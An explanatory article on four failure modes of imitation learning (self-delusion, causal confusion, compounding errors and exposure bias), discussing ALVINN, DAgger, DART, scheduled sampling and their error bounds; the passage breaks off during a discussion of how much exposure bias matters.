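# Four ways imitation fails: self-delusion, causal confusion, compounding errors and exposure bias

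## What imitation learning does, and four ways it fails

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model learns a skill from recordings of an agent that already has it. That agent, the expert, may be a person driving a car, a technician guiding a robot arm, or another program. The model that learns to copy the expert is the imitator. Engineers have used this approach since the 1960s, mostly for vehicles and robots. A language model that learns to continue human text is also an imitator, producing words instead of steering movements. Imitation learning is practical because engineers don't have to write down what good driving consists of if they can record examples of it.

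The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, the kind of training that supplies each input together with its right answer. Someone records demonstrations, which are long lists of pairs: a situation s, and the action a that the expert took in it. From these pairs a learning algorithm fits a policy, a rule π(a | s) that gives the probability of each action for each situation or history. Training adjusts the policy to make this loss small:

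−Σ log π(a | s), summed over all recorded pairs.

A pair adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave that action a probability of 0.1. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, the loss often uses the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values instead of the logarithm.

An early example is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes training it to predict a person's current steering direction from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, which took about five minutes of driving. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) did something similar in a driving simulator, using about 3.3 hours of recordings from the simulator's autopilot to train a network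 that outputs throttle, brake and steering twenty times a second.

The usual check on such a policy is its held-out error, the error on recorded pairs not used in training. Kieto held out 30 per cent of each recording, and on those frames the policy's steering differed from the expert's by about 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kieto calls a low error like this necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability, because every held-out frame comes from a drive in which the expert was in control.

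### Predicting an expert and acting in its place

A rollout is a run in which the imitator acts. The policy receives an observation, its output controls the wheel and pedals, and the car's movement determines the next observation. At twenty decisions a second, a minute of driving involves 1,200 decisions, each depending on the ones before it. In training, by contrast, the next frame always comes from the expert's drive, however bad the policy's prediction on the current one.

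So the inputs that the policy receives in use may differ from those it received in training, which statisticians call covariate shift. Strictly, the term means that the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a program that learned to read adults' handwriting may be given children's, but it should still read a 7 as a 7. In imitation learning, the imitator's own actions cause the shift. Training makes the error small on average over the situations that the expert reached, but performance on the road depends on the average error over the situations that the imitator reaches, and nobody knows those until it drives.

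A second, less obvious difference between predicting and acting arises because experts often know things that are never recorded. A hidden variable is anything that influenced the expert's actions but is absent from the imitator's input. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard a forecast of ice and slow down even where no ice is visible. The cameras record the slow driving but not the forecast.

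Ice in this example is also a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes one seem informative about the other. It makes drivers go slowly and the road slippery, so slow driving and slippery roads occur together in the recordings, even though slow driving doesn't make roads slippery. The textbook guarantees for behavioural cloning don't cover such cases. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they assume that the imitator receives the same observations as the expert, and when it doesn't, the demonstrations generally contain unobserved confounders.

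What we can infer from a confounded variable depends on where its value came from. Conditioning on a value means treating it as evidence of its usual causes. Intervening, written do(a), means setting the value directly, so it gives no evidence of those causes. For example, a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but not if someone pushed the needle down by hand.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, apply this distinction to imitators. When a model only predicts an expert's actions, the past actions in its input are the expert's. Conditioning on them is correct because the expert chose them using what it knew. Once the model chooses the actions, the past actions in its input are its own, and they are not evidence of what an expert knew. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

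### One car, four failures

Suppose a cloned policy drives a car on a winter morning, with its own recent speed among its inputs but no access to the forecast. Half of such mornings are icy, and at any given moment the recorded drivers went fast with probability 0.9 when the road was clear and 0.1 when it was icy. With no evidence about the road, the policy first picks "fast" with probability one half. If it does, its own speed becomes an input. In the recordings, a fast car meant a clear road nine times out of ten, so a policy that has learned their statistics perfectly now behaves as if the road were 90 per cent sure to be clear, and the chance that it goes on driving fast rises from 50 to 82 per cent. But the policy chose its speed at random, so the odds of ice are still even. This error is called self-delusion, because the imitator treats its own action as evidence about a hidden variable.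 A skid would be real evidence, since ice helps cause skids.

Imitation can also fail when the policy's input includes everything the driver knew. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) opens with the example of a car whose dashboard, visible in the input images, has a lamp that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. In the recordings, the lit lamp and braking almost always occur together, so a policy can reach a low loss by braking whenever the lamp is on. This rule works just as well on held-out recordings, but it is useless on the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the pedestrian is visible in the image, but the lamp is off and only braking would turn it on. The lamp is a nuisance correlate, an input that predicts the expert's action without causing it. Causal confusion is the failure that comes from relying on such an input. Switching the lamp on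 by hand would expose the mistake, because the human driver would not brake in response.

The car can fail even with complete information and no misleading lamp. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that small errors remain, either because the network is too limited to reproduce the expert exactly or because the demonstrations are imperfect. If a correction comes slightly late, the car may end up half a metre to the right. The people who recorded the demonstrations kept to the middle of the lane, so no recording shows the road from there or how to get back. The policy's output is then close to guesswork, further errors become more likely, and the car drifts towards the kerb. Errors that grow along a rollout in this way are called compounding errors. Pomerleau had already pointed out, when describing ALVINN, that a person who steers well never demonstrates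 recovery.

Vuorio and colleagues call this drift qualitatively different from the failure on the icy road, because it comes from the limited coverage of the demonstrations and occurs even without a hidden variable. Ortega and colleagues also distinguish the two, arguing that an imitator that predicted the expert exactly would drift little, whereas self-delusion persists however expressive the model is and however much data it has. The icy road calculation supports this, because the policy there had learned its recordings perfectly and still failed.

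A text model illustrates the fourth failure better than a car does. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) uses the sentence "I took a long walk". In training, the model has to predict "walk" from "I took a long", and those four words come from the human sentence even if the model would have chosen others. In use, the preceding words are the model's own output, so if the third word is wrong, every word from the fourth on builds on that mistake. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, because the model has been exposed only to real text and never to its own. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) describes the danger in terms that would also fit the drifting car. An early mistake becomes input, and the model may then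 be in a region that it never visited in training.

Exposure bias is therefore closely related to compounding errors, with the half-written sentence in place of the car's position on the road. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) explains exposure bias as compounding errors, using the terms covariate shift and cascading errors. There are still two reasons to consider text separately. A driving instructor can say what to do half a metre from the kerb, but the training text contains no correct next word for a sentence that has gone wrong. It is also less clear how much harm the mismatch does in text. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026), in a short history of the idea, lists work that questions the size of the problem in open-ended writing.

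### Why the four are hard to tell apart

The failures look the same in the measurements engineers usually have, with low held-out error followed by poor performance in use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, advises developers to supplement the held-out figures with runs of the full task. That is good advice, but a full run will show only that something is wrong, not which failure is responsible.

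The visible symptom is often the same too. The imitator repeats its previous action regardless of feedback, which is called latching. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car approaching a yellow light with its own previous action among its inputs. It brakes once by mistake, that action becomes an input, and so it brakes again. Someone watching the car can't tell which of two causes is responsible. The previous action may be a nuisance correlate, which predicts the next action without being the reason for it. Or, if the recorded drivers braked for hazards that the car's sensors missed, the policy may be treating its own braking as evidence of a hazard, which is self-delusion.

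The same ambiguity arises in text. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. It is told that the menu has tacos instead, and agrees, but offers cheeseburgers again in answer to the next question. They interpret this as self-delusion. A reader familiar with research on text generation might just as easily interpret it as exposure bias, in which a model goes wrong because its own earlier output differs from the text it was trained on.

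Sometimes a symptom suggests the wrong cause. One ALVINN network learned to follow a dirt road with a ditch on its right and drove it well, but swerved from side to side when driving in the opposite direction. Pomerleau examined the network's internal units and found that it relied heavily on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. Without that examination, the swerving could be mistaken for a lack of training in how to recover from errors.

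Papers add to the confusion by explaining and naming these failures differently. De Haan and colleagues wrote that the trouble with shifting inputs in imitation is often due to mistaken causes. Spencer and colleagues replied that the supposed causal failures are themselves covariate shift, driven by feedback from the learner's actions to its inputs. Every variable in the experiments at issue was observed, so they found no true confounder. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, treat latching and self-delusion as one phenomenon and trace it to missing information, whose effect they also describe as covariate shift. A thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), discusses "causal delusion" and "causal confusion" under one heading and illustrates both with the brake light. In November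 2026, Guo, Dong and colleagues, in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still left the choice between "causal confusion" and "covariate shift" open and called the whole family a standing hazard.

"Covariate shift" is acceptable as a loose label for all four failures, since in each one the imitator's own output changes what it receives next. In the strict sense it fits the icy road badly, because the recordings are full of histories of fast driving, and what has changed is the right response to them. The recorded drivers had heard the forecast, so their fast driving is evidence about the road, while the imitator's own fast driving is not.

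The label matters because one cure probably won't work for every failure. Masking the dashboard removes the lamp but doesn't help the imitator deal with ice. More recordings from the middle of the lane won't teach a car to come back from the kerb. To work out from the feel of the road whether there is ice, an imitator needs a longer history of observations and actions, but that history also includes its previous action, a nuisance correlate it can easily learn to rely on. DAgger, the standard remedy for drift, has the expert label the situations that the imitator reached, so it requires an expert who is available to answer. Guo and colleagues observe that most instances of the problem have so far needed their own fix, and that nobody has shown any of these fixes to transfer to another instance.

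When an imitator does well on held-out recordings but badly in use, we still need a way to tell which of the four causes is at work. We also need to know which causes each remedy fixes, including any it was not designed for.

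## A learner that drifts off the track: compounding errors and DAgger

Of the four failures, engineers noticed drifting off course first. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) describes a first network that got its examples of recovery from a program. The program drew 1,200 artificial road scenes, with the road at many positions and angles, and supplied the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead in each one. The network then drove the real van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the university campus.

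When Pomerleau switched to recording a live driver, he used software to create the examples of recovery. It shifted and rotated every camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. It also adjusted the driver's steering for each new image so the van would still head for the same point on the road ahead. Networks trained this way drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. But this method requires knowing the camera's exact position and having a simple rule for correct steering, and in many tasks neither is available.

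Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tested imitation without such a trick in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls, and the game puts it back in the middle. A person steered with a joystick while the kart moved at a fixed speed. The imitator was a linear formula that turned the colours of a 25 by 19 pixel image into a steering value five times a second, and each lap supplied about 1,000 training pairs. The kart kept falling off under ordinary behavioural cloning, and recording more laps didn't help because the laps were much alike and the later ones added hardly anything about recovery.

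### How one mistake becomes many

Suppose that an imitator picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the demonstrations cover. Suppose also that it never recovers, so that its first mistake and every step after it cost one point each. By step t, it has made at least one mistake with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which is about tε when that number is small. The expected cost of a rollout of T steps is the sum of these probabilities:

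Σ [1 − (1 − ε)^t] ≈ ε(1 + 2 + … + T) ≈ εT²/2, summed over t from 1 to T.

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the exact sum is about 4.9 bad steps. An imitator that made mistakes at the same rate but corrected each one immediately would average Tε, or 0.1 bad steps. Doubling the length of the rollout raises this average only to 0.2, but raises the exact sum to 18.8. Both imitators have the same held-out error, one wrong action in a thousand.

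Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss can grow with the square of the rollout's length but no faster. In the form that Ross and colleagues later used, the bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

J(π) is the expected total cost of running the policy π for T steps, when each step costs between 0 and 1. The expert's policy is π*, and ε is the imitator's average error rate in the situations that the expert reached. The factor of one half is gone because the errors may not be spread evenly. An imitator that errs only at the first step, with probability Tε, has the same average error rate. If it never recovers from that error, all T steps cost 1, so its expected cost is T × Tε. This example reaches the bound, so improving on T²ε requires further assumptions about the task or the training.

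### DAgger

The imitator in the kart needed to know the right action in the situations that it got itself into. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects this information in rounds:

1. The expert acts, and the recordings form the first dataset. Train a policy on it.
2. Run the current policy and record the situations that it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of these situations with the action it would have taken there.
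4. Add the new pairs to the dataset and retrain on all of it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and finally keep the policy that does best on validation.

In the simplest version, the imitator has full control during the later rounds and the expert only provides labels. Ross and colleagues also allow the expert to take over at random steps, with a probability that shrinks each round. Early policies make many mistakes, and without this help they can fill the dataset with situations that a better policy would never reach.

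The guarantee for DAgger comes from a second bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

This bound looks similar, but ε is now the error rate in the situations that the imitator reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The proof considers rollouts in which the imitator acts for the first t steps and the expert does the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes who makes one decision, which adds at most u to the cost, and only if the two disagree at that step. Adding this up over all T steps gives uTε. There is no second factor of T, because this ε already includes the errors that the imitator makes after it has strayed.

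DAgger makes this ε small by choosing, in each round, the policy that best fits all the data so far. Learning methods of this type are called no-regret because, over many rounds, their average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one of DAgger's policies must therefore do about that well in the situations it produces itself. Ross and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. The guarantee is useful only if a single policy can do well on the whole mixed dataset. A policy that is too simple to handle both the middle of the track and its edge will have a large ε, so even a linear bound will allow many mistakes.

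The other condition is that mistakes are recoverable, which keeps u small. If the expert can undo any mistake within k steps, u is about k. If a single wrong action ruins the rest of the run, u is about T and the bound is quadratic again. Spencer and colleagues illustrate this with three small artificial tasks. When recovery takes one step, cloning can still lose on the order of T²ε, while DAgger loses Tε. When it takes k steps, DAgger loses kTε. When recovery is impossible, every method can lose T²ε, because the expert's advice is no help after a mistake such as driving off a cliff. The kart track was a favourable case because the game put a fallen kart back in the middle.

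On that track, DAgger's kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With SMILe, an earlier method that picks at random among the policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

The second experiment used Super Mario Bros., where Mario must cross a stage without falling into gaps or being hit by enemies. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, with a time limit of 60 seconds. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of every move. The imitator chose which of four buttons to press, based on 27,152 yes-or-no features of the last four images, Mario's condition and the last six actions. Cloning again stopped improving, however much data the expert supplied. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so no demonstration showed Mario right up against one, and the cloned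 policy often got stuck there. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those positions and later policies learned to get out of them. With DAgger, Mario covered about 2,980 units per stage, or 3,030 when the expert shared control in the early rounds.

Ross and colleagues attribute Mario getting stuck to a lack of recovery examples in the training data. DAgger's success fits that explanation but doesn't prove that drift was the only cause. Repeatedly pushing against a wall is also typical of latching, and the imitator's input included past actions. The expert also saw things that the imitator didn't.

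The third test was reading handwritten words letter by letter, with the previous predicted letter as part of the input. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82 per cent of letters right. One trained with the correct previous letter got 83.6 per cent, and DAgger got 85.5 per cent. The differences are small, perhaps because a wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input, whereas a wrong turn changes the whole view from the kart.

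DAgger needs an expert who can label every new batch, which is less of a problem when the expert is a program. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, a 2026 paper, applies the method to language models that carry out tasks over many steps, with a teacher policy supplying the labels. The motivation is still the improvement from a quadratic to a linear bound.

DAgger doesn't fix every policy that fails in use. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) describes two tasks, tracking animals' behaviour and their limbs, in which cloned policies completed nothing correctly. The researchers collected 50 more examples per task with the model in control 90 per cent of the time, had a program supply the right actions, and retrained. Accuracy stayed at 0 per cent on both tasks. They conclude that the tasks were too hard for the model and that drift wasn't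 the problem. That is plausible, since the policies never placed a single marker. But one batch of 50 examples is a weak test of a method that needed 15 rounds to keep a kart on its track.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) list three objections to DAgger. People find it tedious to supply the corrections, a physical robot may reach dangerous situations while a bad policy controls it, and retraining after each round takes a lot of computing. Instead, they add random noise to the commands an expert gives the robot, so the robot strays a little and the expert has to bring it back. The dataset pairs each situation with the command the expert intended, without the noise. The resulting demonstrations include recoveries, and ordinary cloning can learn from them.

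The noise should resemble the errors that the finished imitator will make. Those errors aren't known in advance, so DART estimates them by training a provisional policy on the first demonstrations and measuring how far its commands differ from the expert's on demonstrations held back from training. These differences determine the size of the noise in each direction. DART can then scale the noise up to match a guess at the final policy's error, because a policy trained on few demonstrations will probably do worse in use than on held-out data.

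Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four simulated walking and running bodies, with a program as the expert. It did as well as DAgger on all four. On the most complex body, a humanoid, DART took a third of the computing time. The noise lowered the expert's score there by only 5 per cent during data collection, while DAgger had to run policies that scored 80 per cent below the expert. The amount of noise mattered, and a version that used a standard level in every direction did badly.

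They then asked four people to teach a real robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard by pushing other items aside. Each person gave 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more by each method. Cloning without noise succeeded 49 per cent of the time, and DART 79 per cent. With a larger noise setting, DART succeeded 72 per cent of the time, possibly because people found it harder to demonstrate well. DART assumes that noise doesn't affect how the expert behaves, which is safer to assume of a program than of a person.

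Noise injection can't always replace DAgger. It provides examples only near the expert's path, so it works if the imitator stays close to that path. An imitator that drifts farther away still has no examples to follow.

### When more demonstrations are enough

In the kart experiment, training on more laps did not help, but in other experiments plain cloning is almost as good as the expert. Spencer and colleagues explain the difference by dividing imitation problems into three regimes, according to whether the imitator can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the situations that the imitator will reach.

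In the easy regime, the expert is realizable, meaning that some setting of the imitator's parameters reproduces the expert's policy exactly. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the error rate ε can then go to zero. In the hard regime, the imitator can't match the expert, so some errors are unavoidable, and they lead to situations that the expert never visits. Spencer and colleagues agree with Ross and colleagues that in this regime only repeated access to the expert prevents quadratic growth.

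They call the case between these the Goldilocks regime. The imitator still can't match the expert, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. They measure this with a density ratio, which is how often the imitator reaches a situation divided by how often the expert does. If the imitator is half a metre off course 5 per cent of the time and the recorded drivers were there 1 per cent of the time, the ratio for that position is 5. If no ratio exceeds C, cloning loses at most TCuε, or T²ε if that is smaller. With C = 5, u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the first bound is 0.5 and the second is 10.

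Engineers who have a simulator can also remove the factor C. They can run the imitator in it, estimate how often it reaches each situation, and give the matching demonstrations more weight in training. The rare recordings from half a metre off course would then count five times as much. Spencer and colleagues call their family of such methods ALICE, and prove that it can reduce the loss to the order of Tε without further input from the expert, provided that the estimated ratios are accurate. They suspect that many real problems belong in this regime, but their experiments don't test this.

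They did test how hard the usual benchmarks are. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 5,349 on Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, against 5,496 for the expert. It scored slightly above the expert on HalfCheetah, a running figure, but well below the expert on Ant, a four-legged figure, where results varied widely. They conclude that most of these benchmarks are in the easy regime and can't show whether a method prevents drift. Laskey and colleagues had found cloning clearly worse than DAgger on a similar walking figure, but they had deliberately made the task harder by keeping only 50 pairs from each demonstration. The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement.

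Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, gave the easy regime a more exact theory. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the one that language models and many other imitators already use. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, they proved that the imitator's expected shortfall in reward is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

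R is the range of the total reward for a run, |Π| is the number of policies the imitator could have learned, and n is the number of recorded runs. The length of a run doesn't appear in the bound, so with a million possible policies, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 14 per cent of R for runs of any length.

The proof avoids the problem of drift by bounding the chance that the imitator and the expert disagree at least once during a whole run. They produce the same situations until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control, and the expert's recordings are a fair test of it. A run with a disagreement can lose at most R, and training with the logarithmic loss keeps the chance of any disagreement below a limit that depends on n but not on T.

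This result is consistent with the quadratic bound, which holds the error rate per step fixed as T grows, so the chance of at least one mistake grows as well. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of recorded runs, and longer runs contain more examples to learn from. Their result requires a realizable expert and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, as almost all policies do in practice. If each step had its own policy, log |Π| would grow with T and the dependence on length would return. The shortfall also grows linearly with T when every step can earn a point, because R then equals T. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that the quadratic rate remains the best possible when the policy is a table of separate entries. For experts that act partly at random, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and in the worst case a task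 with a point per step again needs a number of runs proportional to T².

Foster and colleagues also proved that under these conditions no interactive method, DAgger included, can do better than cloning in general, though DAgger still does better in particular cases. In one of their constructed examples, the expert's first move is very complicated and its second is a simple correction. An imitator that sees only recordings has to learn the complicated move, but one that can query the expert can get that move wrong and learn the correction instead. Interaction may also help when the expert isn't realizable, because the factor of T then returns in the usual analysis of cloning.

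Their experiments agree with the theory. The imitator's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the run on Walker2d or on BeamRider, an Atari game, but it did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings need a more complicated expert. In every case the imitator was a network of the same design as the expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert's policy, but nobody can guarantee this when the expert is a human driver.

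*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, a 2026 reply, considers experts whose feedback is noisy and argues for on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on its own output with a teacher's guidance. The guarantee for its algorithm, NAIL, still contains a term that grows with the length of the run. Under an extra assumption, a different procedure removes that term, but the data it needs then grows with |Π| instead of log |Π|. For a million policies, the factor is 1,000,000 instead of about 14.

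### Steering wheels and other continuous controls

The proof by Foster and colleagues counts how often the imitator disagrees with the expert, which makes sense for discrete actions such as choosing a word or pressing a button. A steering angle is continuous, so the imitator will almost never match the expert's exactly, and it counts as disagreeing at almost every step even if it is off by only a hundredth of a degree. The outcome depends on whether such small differences fade or grow.

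Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10 per cent, for example, an error of 0.001 becomes almost 14 after a hundred steps. They found tasks where this happens even though the system is stable, unlike a pencil balanced on its tip. Disturbances in these tasks die out by themselves, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The result covers any imitator whose action is a smooth function of the current situation, with or without some fixed random noise, and any method of training it only on the expert's recordings.

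The argument involves two possible systems that look the same in the recordings. Each has its own expert, who keeps that system stable but would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation. An imitator that copies the expert closely enough must destabilise one of the two systems, where its small errors multiply. The difficulty depends on the imitator not knowing how the system responds to its actions. In a simulation of such a task, policies that sent zero or random commands did worse than the learned policies at first but better by the end, because their errors didn't accumulate.

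This is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in their experiments on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning is safe when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path, which supports the idea behind DART. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that, in theory, noise of a fixed size in all directions removes the need to query the expert repeatedly. Laskey and colleagues had seen uniform noise fail in practice, but they hadn't adjusted its size to the task, so the two findings may be compatible.

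Changing the form of the policy can also reduce compounding errors. Many robots now use action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and the robot carries them all out before observing again. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the growth of errors, as did a diffusion policy, which generates its actions by a random process that depends on the situation. Engineers had mostly adopted such policies to copy experts who solve a task in several ways, but in this simulation they helped even though the expert used only one.

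*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes the benefit of chunking mainly to its use of older observations. The last action in a chunk depends on an observation from several steps earlier, when the robot had drifted less and its situation was closer to the training data. A policy that looks an eighth as often also has an eighth as many chances to go wrong, but the paper finds that this isn't the main reason chunking helps. An older observation gives a better prediction as long as it is still enough to work out what the expert would do now, and in the paper's experiments it was. This requires that the system responds smoothly and that rollouts start from the same kinds of situation as the demonstrations. If the explanation is right, a policy that acts on slightly old observations should gain much of the same benefit without committing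 to whole chunks. Either way, the robot reacts late to anything unexpected.

Engineers can also turn continuous actions back into discrete ones. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* describes systems that learn a limited set of codes for actions and then predict the codes, much as a language model predicts words. The logarithmic loss works again for the codes, although the actions lose some precision.

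If the imitator makes no errors, all of these losses are zero, whether ε is multiplied by T², uT or an exponential factor. When the expert is realizable, enough data and capacity therefore eliminate compounding errors, because an imitator that always chooses the expert's action never reaches a situation that the expert wouldn't. Laskey and colleagues point out that noise injection brings no improvement in that case. However, a continuous system with exponential error growth may need far more data than anyone can collect.

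## A text model fed its own words: exposure bias

A language model writes by making a long series of decisions, like the imitator that steered the kart. Each decision picks a token, which is a word or a piece of one. The situation is the prefix, all the text so far, and each new token is added to it. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) uses this correspondence to show that the usual way of training language models is behavioural cloning. The loss is the same, except that π(a | s) becomes q(w_t | w_1 … w_{t−1}), the probability the model gives to the recorded token w_t after the recorded tokens before it.

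Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the recorded text replaces whatever the model would have written. Exposure bias is the mismatch between the recorded prefixes the model receives in training and the prefixes it generates itself in use.

The idea of exposure bias is older than the name. *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias* (Chiang and Chen, 2021) traces it to Pomerleau's work on driving. In 2009, Daumé and colleagues proposed SEARN, an algorithm that lets a model use its own predictions during training. Bengio and colleagues offered a remedy for neural text generators in June 2015, and Ranzato and colleagues named the problem "exposure bias" in November of that year.

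### Why a perfect model has no exposure bias

Let P be the distribution of real text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(w_1 … w_T) = P(w_1) × P(w_2 | w_1) × … × P(w_T | w_1 … w_{T−1}).

A model that samples its tokens one by one generates the same text with probability

Q(w_1 … w_T) = q(w_1) × q(w_2 | w_1) × … × q(w_T | w_1 … w_{T−1}).

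Suppose q equals P after every prefix that occurs in real text. Then, for any real text, the two products have the same factors and are equal. A text that never occurs in reality has a first token at which P is zero, and q is zero there too, so the model never writes it. The model therefore generates every text as often as it occurs in the data, and its own prefixes have the same distribution as the training prefixes, even though it never trained on its own output.

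The proof assumes the model samples tokens from q. Many systems instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one it finds. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a perfect model of its tosses would produce only heads under greedy decoding. Strange text from a greedy decoder therefore does not prove exposure bias.

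He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, add that teacher forcing has the right target even when the fit is imperfect. Minimising its loss is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)], summed over all texts x.

This divergence measures how badly Q accounts for samples from P, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The model generates from Q, so the loss applies to its generated text even though every prefix in training is real. But in practice, no model reaches zero. Its small errors change the prefixes it writes, and it may make larger errors on those prefixes.

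### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling to train models on inputs that include their own mistakes. For each prediction during training, the model receives the real previous token with probability ε, and otherwise receives one that it generated. Training starts with ε = 1, because an untrained model produces random words, and then gradually lowers ε.

They tested it on image captions, training on 75,000 pictures and scoring the results with BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with captions written by people. The score rose from 28.8 with ordinary training to 30.6 with the new method, which contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning contest. Feeding the model only its own words from the start gave 11.2. Mixing in random words from the dictionary gave 29.2, so part of the improvement may have come from noise in the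 input rather than practice on the model's own mistakes.

Scheduled sampling changes the input but not the label, which is always the next word of the recorded text. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a model that has written "I took a walk" when the recorded sentence is "I took a long walk". The label for the fifth word is still "walk", so the model is trained to continue with "I took a walk walk".

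Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this does damage even with unlimited data. Suppose half the data are "salt lake" and half "hong kong", and the first word in training is always the model's own. The model writes "salt" half the time, whichever phrase is on record. After "salt", the label is therefore "lake" in half of the cases and "kong" in the other half. The model learns to write "lake" after "salt" only half the time, and a quarter of its output is "salt kong". Ordinary training would have learned both phrases perfectly. If the coin supplies the real first word with probability ε, the model learns "lake" after "salt" with probability

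ε + (1 − ε)/2,

which is 75 per cent for ε = 0.5. Only ε = 1, which is ordinary training, gives the right answer.

Huszár concluded that scheduled sampling pushes a model to ignore the prefix and learn which words are common at each position. He suspected that the captioning system did well partly because its training stopped before it learned to do this. *Professor Forcing* (2016), which proposed a different remedy for exposure bias, accepted that scheduled sampling doesn't reliably recover the true distribution.

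Like DAgger, scheduled sampling trains the model on situations it produces itself, but without an expert to label them. Ranzato and colleagues wrote that working out the best next word after an arbitrary prefix was generally intractable. Their method, MIXER, needs no such labels because it scores complete texts. It starts from an ordinarily trained model, gradually lets it write more of the text itself, and uses reinforcement learning to raise the score. MIXER did better than ordinary training and scheduled sampling on summaries, translations and captions.

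Huszár offered another explanation for poor generated text. KL(P ‖ Q) penalises a model heavily for giving real text a low probability, but only lightly for writing things nobody would write. For example, a model that writes nonsense 10 per cent of the time and is otherwise perfect has a divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.1. A model too simple to fit the data tends to spread its probability too widely, so some of its output is bad whatever the prefix. Huszár would have preferred to minimise the reverse divergence, KL(Q ‖ P), which is infinite for the model that sometimes writes nonsense. But calculating it requires knowing the real probability of whatever the model writes, and a training set contains only examples of real text.

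### The dispute over how much it matters

If generated prefixes do serious harm, a model should write much better after a real one. He et al. tested this by having a network trained on Wikipedia articles continue both real prefixes and its own. By several automatic measures, real prefixes improved the next 20 tokens by about 1 per cent at most, and the gain was no larger for 60-token prefixes than for 20-token ones. Human raters also saw little difference: on a scale from 0 to 5, they gave continuations of 60-token prefixes an average quality score of 3.61 when the prefix was real and 3.59 when the model had written it.

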